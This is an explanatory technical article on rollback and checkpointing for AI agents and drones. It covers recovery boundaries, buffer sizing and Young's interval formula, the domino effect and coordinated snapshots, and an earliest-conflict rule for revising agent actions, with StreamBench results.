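# Rollback to the last safe state in autonomous systems, and what it cannot undo

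## What rollback is and which state it restores

Rollback is a way to recover a computer system after an error. The system, or a person in charge of it, replaces the present state with a copy saved earlier and lets the work continue from there. Databases have used rollback for decades, and developers now build it into autonomous systems, meaning software and machines that choose their next action without a person approving each one. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of rollback in AI agents, cites an enterprise survey from the same year in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures.

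Suppose a software agent keeps a shop's price list and writes to its customers. At 9:00 it saves a copy of its files and its working record (the conversation so far and the tasks still to do). At 9:05 it converts the prices into the wrong currency. At 9:07 it emails the list to a customer, and at 9:20 a checking program reports that the prices make no sense. Rolling back to the last safe state means restoring the 9:00 files and record. This repairs the price list, but the email stays in the customer's inbox. The 9:00 record also contains no trace of the email, so the agent may well send another one.

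A delivery drone's satellite receiver might start to report a position 40 metres east of the true one. The flight software can discard the bad readings and restore the last position that agreed with the other sensors, but the drone has kept flying. If the restored position is ten seconds old and the drone moves at 15 metres per second, it is up to 150 metres out, a larger error than the one it was meant to correct. Restoring saved data also doesn't return the aircraft to its earlier location or recharge its battery. To get back to a safe state, the drone has to work out its current position afresh and meanwhile do something unlikely to hurt anyone, such as slowing down or landing.

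### What a checkpoint covers

A system's state is everything that determines what it does next. For the agent, this includes its memory, files and pending work. For the drone, it also includes speed, height and battery charge. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, counts physical condition as part of a system's "total state", alongside computation, communication, stored information and interconnection. Software can save and reload stored information. It can also record a physical condition, but loading the record does not restore the condition.

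A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of the state, and rollback replaces the current state with an earlier checkpoint. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell) describes the checkpoint as a saved state that existed "prior to error detection". A state saved before an error is detected can still contain that error, which is called latent until a monitor reports it. If the price-list agent had saved another checkpoint at 9:10, that checkpoint would fit the definition but contain the wrong prices. The fifteen minutes between the fault at 9:05 and the report at 9:20 are the detection delay, and any checkpoint from that interval is suspect.

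Every checkpoint also leaves things out. The recovery boundary is the line between what a checkpoint restores and what it leaves as it is. Wu and colleagues examined 12 agent systems and found that designers draw this line in three main places:

- LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents as a graph of steps, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps. It leaves files alone.
- The agents Hermes and Cline save project files in a hidden version history, but not running programs or files elsewhere on the computer. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history, or both.
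- E2B, which runs agents inside isolated cloud machines, captures the machine's whole file system and memory, running processes included.

The outside world is everything beyond the boundary that is not part of the system itself, such as other people's accounts, physical objects, and what people know.

After a rollback, then, different parts of the situation date from different times. Wu and colleagues write this as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

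X = ( S(t₀) ⊕ ρ , W(tᵣ) )

X is the whole configuration from which work resumes. S(t₀) is the parts inside the recovery boundary, as they were when the system saved the checkpoint at time t₀. ρ (rho) is the system's own parts that the checkpoint does not cover. These may have kept their latest values or restarted from something older, or someone may have rebuilt them from another source. The sign ⊕ joins the two groups into one internal state. W(tᵣ) is the outside world at tᵣ, the moment of the rollback. After a rollback, the system therefore combines restored parts from t₀ with uncovered parts from other times, and it operates in the outside world as it is now.

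One of the study's examples shows why the mixture matters. A coding agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. If recovery then restores the files from before the repair but keeps the later note, the agent has a vulnerable file and a record of passed tests, so it may submit that file. The file and the note are both genuine, but they never existed together. A more complete checkpoint shrinks ρ, and one that covers every internal part removes it, but W(tᵣ) stays in the formula however much the checkpoint covers.

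The single time t₀ is also an idealisation, because a system that copies its parts one after another may save the result of a step without the step that produced it. For a checkpoint to be consistent, Wu and colleagues require that if one saved part reflects an event, the other saved parts reflect anything they did to help cause it.

### Backward and forward recovery

Engineers distinguish backward recovery, which returns a system to a saved state, from forward recovery, which brings it to a new acceptable state. Randell and Lee (1978) gave each its own heading in a survey of fault tolerance. Restoring the price list is backward recovery, but the drone needs forward recovery. One method is roll-forward, which computes the present state from an old trusted state and the commands issued since. For example, adding ten seconds of commanded flight to a trusted position from ten seconds ago gives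 an estimate of where the drone is now.

Rollback is attractive because nobody has to understand what went wrong. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, its main assumptions are that designers cannot foresee the faults and that the system can restore an earlier error-free state. Forward recovery, which moves the system to a new state, typically uses fewer resources and succeeds more often, according to the same slides. But it depends on assessing the damage and suits only the application it was written for, so it handles unexpected damage poorly. Avižienis and colleagues describe combining the two by trying rollback first and using forward recovery if the error persists.

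The problem may well persist after a rollback, since restoring the state does not remove the fault. If the price-list agent picked the wrong currency because of a misleading instruction, and the instruction is still there at 9:00, the agent will probably pick the wrong currency again.

The computer scientist Brian Randell proposed an early answer to this problem in 1975. His paper *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, reprinted as Randell (1978), addresses errors caused by leftover design mistakes, "rather than merely the occasional malfunctioning of hardware components". It proposes the recovery block, which restores the earlier state and then tries a different program. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes the procedure. The system runs a primary version of a piece of code. Just before the code first changes a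 variable that the rest of the program uses, the system saves the old value. When the code finishes, the system runs an acceptance test. If the result passes, the program moves on. If the result fails, or the code crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores the old values and runs an alternate version. When no alternates remain, the block fails, and any larger block around it restores its own, earlier starting state and tries its own alternate.

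In one of Melliar-Smith's examples, a program sorts a list of numbers. The acceptance test checks that the output is in order and has the same total as the input. It does not check that the numbers are the same ones, because that would take more computation. So an alternate that turned 2, 7, 3 into 4, 4, 4 would pass. The mechanism restores the earlier state reliably enough, but only when the output fails the test.

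Databases have their own form of backward recovery. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defines a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect, in which case the transaction commits, or leave no effect, in which case it aborts. He sorts actions into three kinds. Some, such as operations on temporary files, need no undoing. Ordinary database updates are "protected", meaning that the system can undo them and must do so if the transaction aborts. "Real" actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, cannot be undone once they have happened. The agent's email and the drone's flight are real actions in this sense. Once a transaction has committed, Gray's only remedy is another transaction, such as paying an underpaid person the difference. This is a form of compensation, a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the exact earlier situation.

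### Two meanings of "safe state"

"Safe state" can mean either a stored configuration that a person or a test has judged correct, like the agent's 9:00 files, or a physical condition in which harm is unlikely, like a drone on the ground with its rotors stopped.

Calling a stored configuration "safe" is a modest claim. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* describes recovery as leading to a state "without detected errors", which may still contain undetected ones. The physical meaning of "safe" is closer to how Avižienis and colleagues define safety in the same paper, as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment".

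A system can be safe in one sense but not the other. If a drone in flight restores a flawless software state with a heading and speed that were right ten seconds ago, it may fly into a building that is now in front of it. A grounded drone is harmless even if its stored position data is wrong, but it can't deliver parcels, and the same paper lists availability and safety among the properties that can conflict. A machine in motion may therefore need a simpler, verified fallback controller to keep it within safe limits before its software restores anything.

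Even whether a saved state counts as safe depends on who is judging. The last safe decision state is the latest saved state that precedes the faulty decision and from which acceptable behaviour is still possible. The price-list agent's faulty decision appears to be the conversion at 9:05, but the trouble may have started earlier. The agent may have read a mislabelled exchange-rate table at 8:50, or the shopkeeper may have asked at 8:30 for "the usual currency" without naming it. If the trouble started with either of those, the 9:00 checkpoint was saved too late to be safe.

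Melliar-Smith saw this as a general problem. Several different changes to a program could have prevented the same failure, so someone has to make what he calls a subjective judgement about which program was intended. That judgement determines what the fault was, which data are wrong and when the state became erroneous. His definitions also depend on having a specified service to compare the behaviour with. He excluded systems that determine their own goals and algorithms because he thought nobody yet understood them well enough to consider their reliability. An AI agent with an open-ended instruction seems closer to those systems than to the flight-control programs he was writing about.

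The judgement that a checkpoint is safe can also change with time. The agent's new checkpoint looked fine at 9:10 but not at 9:20. A state that was safe when saved can also become unsafe as circumstances change. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that saves a list of employees who may receive sensitive documents. One of them leaves the organisation, a rollback restores the old list, and the agent sends the next document to a former employee. Similarly, a drone that had enough charge to fly home when it saved its route may not have enough when that route is restored.

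### The steps and their limits

A complete recovery runs through seven steps. For the two imaginary systems they look like this:

| Step | Price-list agent | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Save | Copies files and working record at 9:00 and 9:10 | Logs trusted positions and the commands that follow |
| Detect | Checker reports the prices at 9:20 | Monitor finds the satellite reading at odds with other sensors |
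| Halt | Agent stops before its next action | Drone leaves its route and slows down |
| Choose | 9:00, because the 9:10 copy contains the error | Last position on which the sensors agreed |
| Restore | Files and record return to 9:00 | Software computes the present position from the old one |
| Resume | Agent redoes the conversion, with a note that an email has gone out | Drone continues or lands |
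| Repair outside effects | Shop sends the customer a correction | Operator deals with the late parcel and any damage |

The full phrase "bounded rollback to the last safe decision state" combines ideas from several fields and is not a standard term. "Bounded" refers to limits on the number of retries, the recovery time and the history the system keeps.

A recovery block can retry only until it runs out of alternate versions of the code. Melliar-Smith calculated that this limit matters little, because adding versions beyond the second makes almost no difference to the chance of an undetected error, while the acceptance test's miss rate matters a great deal. His calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which he admits is unrealistic for some faults. Unlimited retries can do harm. Wu and colleagues point out that when a check involves chance, each rollback gives bad work another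 opportunity to pass. If a check wrongly passes a defective result one time in ten, ten independent attempts give a 65% probability that it passes at least once.

The acceptable recovery time depends on what the system is doing. A two-second recovery makes no difference to the price-list agent, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time.

A system that limits its history may have deleted every checkpoint from before a fault by the time a monitor reports it, leaving no clean state to restore. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, while LangGraph sets no default limit. Keeping more checkpoints doesn't always help when several processes exchange messages, because rolling one back can force the others to roll back too. *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes* (Shin and Lee, 1984) connects unbounded rollback with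 processes that set up their recovery blocks independently. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) describes the worst case, where a single error leaves a whole group of interacting processes unable to recover. The 1975 paper named this the domino effect.

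## How much history to keep in the safe-state buffer

When a monitor reports a fault, the safe-state buffer must still hold a checkpoint from before that fault. If faults can go unnoticed for twelve minutes, a buffer that covers ten may contain only checkpoints saved after the fault. The detection delay therefore sets the minimum length of the history. The timing of the saves determines how many checkpoints that history contains and how much work a rollback discards.

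### What goes into the buffer, and when

For a software agent, a complete entry contains the conversation record, the files and the running programs. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that protects agents against crashes during training, requires all three to date from the same completed action. Many tools save less. Git, the standard version-history tool for source code, does not save running programs, installed packages or any file that nobody has added to it.

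*A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a buffer that stores a robot's estimates of its own position and motion, the output of its fault detectors and the time of each save. The buffer also stores every command sent to the motors between saves, for use in roll-forward.

The simplest schedule is to save at fixed intervals. Other systems save at natural boundaries in the work. LangGraph saves after each round of steps in its graph, and the agent system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) saves immediately before every action. The University of Washington's *Data Integrity* slides recommend an extra backup before a risky update. These schedules combine well because regular saves limit the lost work, and a save just before a risky action gives an exact return point if the action turns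 out badly. The extra save depends on someone or something recognising the risk beforehand.

Saving takes time, but agents spend much of their time waiting for a language model to respond, and their files usually don't change during these pauses. Zhou and colleagues save during the pauses, and only when the expected benefit outweighs any delay that would extend past them. In a software-engineering task measured in *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and branching agent states, most of the time needed for even full snapshots fell within the pauses. Less of it would if saves were more frequent or the model responded faster.

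### Provisional and confirmed checkpoints

A new checkpoint is provisional as long as a monitor could still report a fault that occurred before the save. The price-list agent's 9:10 copy, for example, looked fine until the alarm at 9:20. A checkpoint is confirmed once the maximum detection delay has passed without an alarm.

The robot software of Sridhar and colleagues applies this rule during recovery, using only checkpoints older than the longest detection time of any of its detectors. DeLorean, a recovery system for drones, uses a buffer of two windows for a similar purpose. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), describes a method based on the same idea. Several computers save checkpoints at roughly the same time by their own clocks. Each then waits for the largest possible clock difference plus the longest time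 it takes to detect a failure elsewhere in the system. If no failure is detected in that time, the joint checkpoint is valid.

Confirmation is only as reliable as the monitor, because checkpoints containing a kind of fault the monitor never detects are still confirmed on schedule.

### The minimum number of checkpoints

Let D be the longest possible detection delay. When an alarm comes, the fault is at most D old, so any checkpoint at least D old was saved before the fault. The buffer must always hold one such checkpoint.

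The hardest moment is just after a save. The newest n checkpoints then have ages 0, T, 2T and so on up to (n − 1)T, and the oldest of them has to be at least D old:

(n − 1) × T ≥ D, so n ≥ ⌈D/T⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A rollback discards at most D + T of work, because if the newest checkpoint that is old enough were older than D + T, the next one would be old enough too.

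If the price-list agent saves every 5 minutes and the shop's checker reports every fault within 12, the buffer needs four checkpoints (12/5 = 2.4, rounded up to 3, plus 1). At 9:15 it holds the copies from 9:00, 9:05, 9:10 and 9:15. With room for only three, the 9:15 save would have replaced the 9:00 copy. A fault at 9:04 would then have spoiled every copy left in the buffer, and the checker might not report it until 9:16. With room for four, the 9:00 copy stays until 9:17, when the 9:05 copy is confirmed and the agent's software can delete the older one. The agent loses the most work when a fault occurs just before 9:05 and the checker reports it just before 9:17. It then returns to 9:00 and loses almost 17 minutes of work.

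| Time between saves | Maximum detection delay | Checkpoints needed | Most work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 12 minutes | 13 | 13 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 | 8 minutes |

Saving five times as often more than triples the number of copies but reduces the loss by four minutes. A faster monitor works much better, with fewer copies and half the loss.

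If saves are irregular, as they are when an agent saves before each action, a fixed number of copies covers an unpredictable length of time. A limit of 20, such as the one in Hermes, reaches back at least 95 minutes when saves are 5 minutes apart, but only 9.5 minutes when the agent saves every 30 seconds. It is safer to delete by age, keeping every checkpoint younger than D and the newest one that is older. Deletion should also stop as soon as an alarm sounds, or the last good copy may be deleted while somebody is still looking for the cause.

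### When the delay has no firm maximum

Few monitors are guaranteed to detect an error within a maximum delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies supercomputers whose data can become corrupted without a crash. Such an error is detected only when the program uses the corrupted data. Similarly, a wrong price for a product that nobody orders could remain in the price list for months.

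Without a maximum, a designer can only choose how many faults the buffer may miss. A common assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are frequent and long ones increasingly rare. If the mean delay is m, the share of faults that stay hidden for longer than a window W is

P(delay > W) = e^(−W/m)

If the delay between a fault and its detection is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes, a 30-minute window will miss e⁻³ of faults, or about 5%. By the time these faults are detected, every checkpoint from before they occurred has been discarded. With checkpoints every 5 minutes, a 30-minute window requires seven checkpoints. Missing only 1% of faults requires a 46-minute window and eleven checkpoints, and missing only 0.1% requires 69 minutes and fifteen checkpoints.

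This appears to require few resources, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If most faults are detected within minutes and a few go undetected for weeks, the mean detection time may still be modest while the true miss rate is far higher than the formula gives.

Aupy and colleagues also analyse checking the data immediately before each save. Only data that passes is saved, so a rollback always finds a valid checkpoint. When checks are slow, it can be more efficient to run them less often than the saves. In one of their examples, a check takes 100 seconds and a save takes 6, and the best plan is to check at every third checkpoint. The guarantee holds only if the check catches every error. That assumption may be reasonable for flipped bits in a computer's memory, but it is much less reasonable for an agent's decisions, where a check can be as weak as the sorting test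 that accepted 4, 4, 4 in place of 2, 7, 3.

### Slow corruption

Some faults have no clear starting moment. Suppose the price-list agent recalculates its prices every few minutes and always rounds down, losing a fraction of a cent each time. No single update looks wrong. Two days later the checker finds that the prices are 3% too low, and by then all four checkpoints contain the drift. The oldest counts as confirmed, because no alarm came during its provisional period. INTERSECT's *Rollback*, a design pattern for networks of scientific instruments, recommends skipping the spoiled snapshots and going back to the most recent correct one, but here the buffer no longer holds a correct snapshot.

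Extending the recent history to cover two days at 5-minute intervals would require storing 576 saves. Aupy and colleagues suggest, as a question for later research, keeping some older checkpoints instead of only the latest few. The shop could keep its four recent copies and the last seven daily ones. These eleven copies always reach back at least six days. The daily copies are further apart, so by the D + T rule, with T now equal to one day, the shop can lose up to three days of work to a fault that took two days to surface, but it still has a correct price list to start from.

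### Young's formula for the interval

None of this determines T. The classic answer comes from Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, a two-page note published in 1974:

T = √(2 × C × M)

C is the time it takes to save one checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints, and M is the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. A failure occurs on average halfway between two checkpoints and loses T/2 of work, so failures take up a fraction T/(2M). Saving more often raises the first fraction and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives T = √(2CM).

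Young's example was an IBM 360/50 computer on which a checkpoint took 15 seconds and failures came about every 14.7 hours. His formula gives a checkpoint interval of 21 minutes. At that interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work each take about 1.2% of the time, or 2.4% together. Saving every 5 minutes would waste 5.3% of the time, and saving every two hours would waste 7%.

C includes only the time that saving adds to the run. On large systems, a save can continue in the background for several minutes but add only seconds, as *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out. The formula's other assumptions matter more for agents. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) lists a constant interval and a constant save time among them. It leaves open whether the formula is accurate for programs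 whose tasks vary as they run, such as an agent that spends one second on one action and an hour on the next. Young also assumed that failures come at random, although he knew that in practice they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't."

The formula minimises lost work, which is a different goal from safety. It measures every failure by the machine time needed to repeat the work. If a shop's agent fails once a month and each save takes 15 seconds, the formula gives a best interval of nearly two and a half hours between saves, whether the failure is a crash or an email to every customer with the wrong prices.

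The formula also contains no detection delay, because Young assumed that a failure becomes visible essentially when it occurs. Aupy and colleagues showed that adding a delay leaves the best interval unchanged, as long as the system can keep every checkpoint and can tell which ones are good. The delay adds the same lost time to every error however often the system saves, so it acts like extra downtime. A designer who follows Young therefore gets the interval T, but must still use the detection delay D to work out how many checkpoints to keep.

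Skipping that step can leave a system with no good checkpoint. Aupy and colleagues model a ten-day computation on a machine that has an error every 8.76 hours, with a mean detection delay of about 17 minutes and room for three checkpoints. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is around 100 minutes, and the risk of having no good checkpoint at some point in the run is 1 in 2,617. If saving and restoring are ten times faster, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to 1 in 2.

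Three checkpoints half an hour apart guarantee a window of only about an hour, and roughly 2.5% of errors stay hidden longer than that. About 27 errors occur in ten days, so the chance that at least one of them outlasts the window is around a half. Stretching the interval to 111 minutes cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raises the share of wasted time from under 10% to 15%. Keeping more checkpoints would also cut the risk, if there is room for them.

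### The domino effect

When several processes exchange messages, rolling one back can force the others to roll back too. If the sender returns to a time before it sent a message, the receiver still holds a message that nobody sent in the restored history. The receiver then has to return to a time before the message arrived.

Suppose a pricing agent saves at 9:00, 9:03 and 9:07, and an ordering agent at 9:00, 9:05 and 9:09. The ordering agent sends messages at 9:02 and 9:06, and the pricing agent replies at 9:04 and 9:08. At 9:10 the pricing agent crashes.

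| Agent | Goes back to | Message it has now not sent | Checkpoint that already contains the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 9:07 | 9:08 | Ordering, 9:09 |
| Ordering | 9:05 | 9:06 | Pricing, 9:07 |
| Pricing | 9:03 | 9:04 | Ordering, 9:05 |
| Ordering | 9:00 | 9:02 | Pricing, 9:03 |
| Pricing | 9:00 | none | none |

Because of this domino effect, the two agents lose everything since 9:00, although each had a checkpoint only a few minutes old. The D + T limit no longer holds, because it applies only when a system can return to its own checkpoints without regard to any other system's. Saving checkpoints independently also wastes storage, since some never form a consistent state with the others. Elnozahy and colleagues report that N processes may need to keep up to N(N + 1)/2 useful checkpoints, which is 55 for ten processes.

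One solution is to save together. In the plainest version, a coordinator tells every process to stop, finish receiving the messages already on their way and save a tentative checkpoint. When all have confirmed, the coordinator declares the set permanent, and each process deletes its old copy. (These checkpoints are tentative only until every process has saved. They can still contain an undetected fault.)

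Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, a paper from 1985, found a way to do this without stopping the work. They illustrate the difficulty with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. An observer might record the first process while it holds the token, and then record the connection just after the process has sent it. The combined record shows two tokens. If the observer looks at the connection first and the process second, it shows none. Their procedure avoids both errors with a special message called a marker:

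1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before it sends anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, notes that the connection the marker came from is empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing connections.
3. On every other incoming connection, it notes the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before the marker arrives there. These messages were still on their way.

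The procedure needs connections that deliver every message in order. Any message a process sends after recording its state then arrives behind a marker, so the receiver has already recorded its own state. The snapshot therefore can't show a message as received but not sent, and if all processes return to the same snapshot, no process has to roll back further. The recorded states may never have all existed at the same moment, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have reached that combination from the state in which the recording began, and could have gone on from it to the state in which the recording ended.

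Elnozahy and colleagues write that with coordinated snapshots, each process needs to keep only one permanent checkpoint. This is true for the failures their survey covers, in which a process simply stops. For faults that surface late, the buffer needs the same ⌈D/T⌉ + 1 snapshots as before, each covering the whole group.

Message logging is another way to keep one process's rollback from forcing others to roll back. Each process stores the messages it receives. After a crash, it restores its own checkpoint and replays the stored messages in their original order. This returns it to the state it had before the crash and produces the same outgoing messages, so the other processes don't have to roll back. According to Johnson and Zwaenepoel, in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, the domino effect cannot occur if every message eventually reaches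 the log. The log must capture everything unpredictable that affects the process. For an AI agent, that includes the language model's responses, since the same prompt can produce a different response the second time.

Replaying the log exactly repeats any bad decision in it. If the pricing agent chose the wrong currency at 9:05, it has to stop the replay just before then and act differently. The messages it originally sent after 9:05 no longer match its behavior, so their receivers have to roll back too. But with complete logs, each receiver can replay until just before the first bad message arrived, so none of them has to return to a time before 9:05.

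### Storage and isolation

If an agent's virtual machine takes up 20 gigabytes, four full copies need 80 gigabytes and thirteen need 260. The usual way to reduce this is to store one full copy and then only the changes, as the University of Washington slides describe. But restoring a late copy then requires all the pieces before it, and one damaged piece can corrupt every later copy that depends on it. Small robots face tighter limits. The method from Sridhar and colleagues can use less memory by saving less often, but the robot then has to roll forward over a longer stretch. This increases the error in its estimated position, and the computation may take too long to finish within one control step.

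A crash during a save can leave an incomplete checkpoint, so Zhou and colleagues make a checkpoint available only when all its parts have been saved. A checksum, a short number computed from the data, can later show whether a stored copy has changed.

The buffer must also survive the failure it is meant to repair. Elnozahy and colleagues match the storage to the failure: another process's memory is enough if only one process can fail at a time, a local disk is enough for temporary failures, and a permanent failure of the machine requires storage outside it. With an autonomous agent, the failure can also be a command that the agent issues with valid credentials. If those credentials can delete both the files and the backups, a copy on another continent is as exposed as one on the same disk. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, says backups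 are valuable because they are physically and logically separate from the main data, whereas PocketOS lost its backups along with its data.

The agent may request a save, but it must not be able to change or delete a checkpoint. A separate service with its own credentials should delete checkpoints by age. If it kept only the latest four, an agent stuck in a loop could replace every good checkpoint by saving four times. The buffer must also be outside the recovery boundary. If it were on the agent's own disk, restoring that disk to 9:00 would erase every checkpoint and log entry made since.

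Isolated copies can still fail to load, so the University of Washington slides recommend testing the restore process. A test also measures how long a restore takes. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting user data, describes a 2011 Gmail incident in which four days without data was perhaps too long. It proposes 24 hours as a starting point for the limit on time without data in Google's office applications.

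## Choosing which earlier state to return to

The newest checkpoint is often the wrong one to restore, even though returning to it discards the least work, because a monitor reacts to a bad result and the decision that caused it may have come many steps earlier. In the price-list example, the 9:10 copy contains the wrong prices. The 9:00 copy contains the right prices, but if the agent had read the mislabelled exchange-rate table at 8:50, that copy's working record would already contain the wrong rate, and the agent would use it again. In that case, only a checkpoint from before 8:50 would be free of both errors.

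### From the alarm back to the decision

Tracing an alarm to its cause requires a log of what each step read and wrote. The investigator, a person or a program, starts with the value that set off the alarm and finds the last step that wrote it. If that step handled its inputs correctly, one of the inputs was already wrong, and the investigator traces that input to its source. The search ends at a step that turned good inputs into a bad output, or at bad data that came in from outside. Here the conversion at 9:05 multiplied correctly but used a bad rate from a table that was wrong before the agent opened it. The last safe decision state is therefore the one just before 8:50, and somebody has to correct the table before the agent resumes.

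A quicker method is to run the checker on the stored checkpoints. If an error stays in the data once it has appeared, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Four tests are enough for sixteen checkpoints. But this finds the first checkpoint where the symptom is visible. The checker would pass the 9:00 copy, whose prices are fine, and miss the bad rate in the record.

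Tracing is harder when a language model makes the decisions, because each response can depend on anything in the conversation so far. The log then contains hundreds of inputs that could have affected a single decision. An investigator can remove a suspect input and run the step again, but has to repeat the test several times because the responses vary between runs.

### What wrong alarms cost

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one of them is faulty. Its monitor catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good actions. That gives about ten false alarms and one real one a day, so an alarm has a 9% chance of being real. If every alarm led to a rollback that discarded 17 minutes of work, the false alarms alone would waste almost three hours of work a day. They can also do damage outside the system, for example when the agent sends a correction for an email that was right.

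A missed fault does no harm at first, but later steps build on it, the system sends more messages, and eventually the buffer deletes the last checkpoint from before the fault.

If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm from letting a real fault continue and R the cost of a rollback, then rolling back at once is worthwhile when

p × H > R

With p at 9%, a rollback is justified only if the harm would be more than eleven times the loss from rolling back. Emailing wrong prices to every customer probably meets that test, but misspelling a product name doesn't. It is often better to pause for a second check first, because a pause loses little and the check raises or lowers p before anyone discards work.

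### The earliest-conflict rule

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, work out the best return point for a related problem, in which a user changes the request while an agent is still working on it. Some of the agent's completed actions then conflict with the new request, and the agent has to decide how far back to go. The answer depends on which kinds of action it has taken:

- Idempotent actions (I) leave the world as it was. Reading a file is one.
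- Reversible actions (R) have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file it has created.
- Compensable actions (K) have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as a correction after an email or a cancellation for a fee.
- Irreversible actions (X) have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

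K and X together correspond roughly to the "real" actions in Gray's scheme. If the agent has completed n steps and returns to the point just after step k, the cost is

Cost(k) = C_comp(k+1 … n) + C_waste(k+1 … n)

The first term is the cost of undoing or compensating for the later steps, and the second is the work lost with them. Zhai and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. A return point is usable if, and only if, every K or X action before it still fits the new request.
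2. Moving the return point earlier never lowers the compensation cost.
3. Moving it earlier never lowers the amount of discarded work.

The proof takes a few lines. Let step b be the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new request. Any return point after b would keep the conflict, so the first assumption rules it out. Among the points that remain, moving earlier never makes either cost smaller. The latest of them, just after step b − 1, is therefore at least as cheap as any other. (The paper calls this point the unique minimum, but the assumptions as stated allow ties.)

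The algorithm, called the Revision Absorber, follows directly:

1. Go through the completed actions from first to last. For each K or X action, ask a language model whether it still fits the new request, and stop at the first that doesn't. If they all fit, keep everything.
2. From the conflicting action onwards, run the inverse of each R action and the compensation for each K action. An X action goes to a fallback routine, because the agent can no longer meet the new request in full.
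3. Cut the agent's record back to just before the conflict. Let the agent plan again from that record, the new request and the world as it is now.

In the published version, the second step works from the oldest action to the newest. The reverse order would be safer, because an agent that created a folder and then put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder.

### A six-step example

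A shop's agent is preparing a sale. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Step | Action | Class | Cost to undo or offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the shopkeeper's instructions and the stock list | I | 0 |
| 2 | Drafts a price list with 20% off | R | 1 |
| 3 | Books newspaper space for Saturday | K | 10 |
| 4 | Emails customers that everything is 20% off | K | 5 |
| 5 | Puts the sale prices on the website | R | 1 |
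| 6 | Orders 500 paper bags | K | 8 |

After step 6 the shopkeeper lowers the discount to 10%. The newspaper booking still fits, because the agent hasn't sent the text of the advertisement yet. The email is the earliest conflict, so the rule returns the agent to the point after step 3. If each discarded step counts as one unit, the choices are:

| Return to the point after | Compensation | Discarded steps | Total |
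|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4, 5 or 6 | not allowed, keeps the email | | |
| Step 3 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Step 2 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Step 1 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| The start | 25 | 6 | 31 |

The rule finds the lowest-cost return point, but another kind of repair may cost less. The agent cancels the paper bags at a cost of 8 units, although the shop needs them whatever the discount is. Correcting only the email and the website would cost 6 units and discard two steps, for a total of 8. The theorem doesn't cover repairs of this kind, because it compares only ways of dropping everything after some point. It also fails if undoing more costs less, as when a hotel charges for changing one night but lets guests cancel the whole stay for free. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this exception and report that it doesn't occur in their tests.

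The rule may not return the agent to an early enough state when the trigger is a fault instead of a new request. Suppose the shopkeeper had written 10% all along and the agent misread it in step 1. Reading is a class I action, so the rule does not apply to it. The agent still returns to the point after step 3, with "20%" in its record, and may well send the same email again. After a fault, the earliest conflict therefore gives only the latest possible return point. The search for the cause may lead to an earlier one, unless someone adds a correction to the agent's record.

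### How the rule did on StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their own set of three tasks with 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. They varied the share of tools in classes I and R from 25% to 100%. In the main experiment, the user's change arrived immediately after the agent's first K or X action and contradicted it. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a second instance of the model scored each result three times on a scale from 1 to 5. The 1,008 runs were divided equally among seven policies, six of which appear here:

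| Policy | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Undo and compensation calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Return to a checkpoint saved every five steps | 2.96 | 3.35 | 2.26 |
| Continue with the new request, no rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

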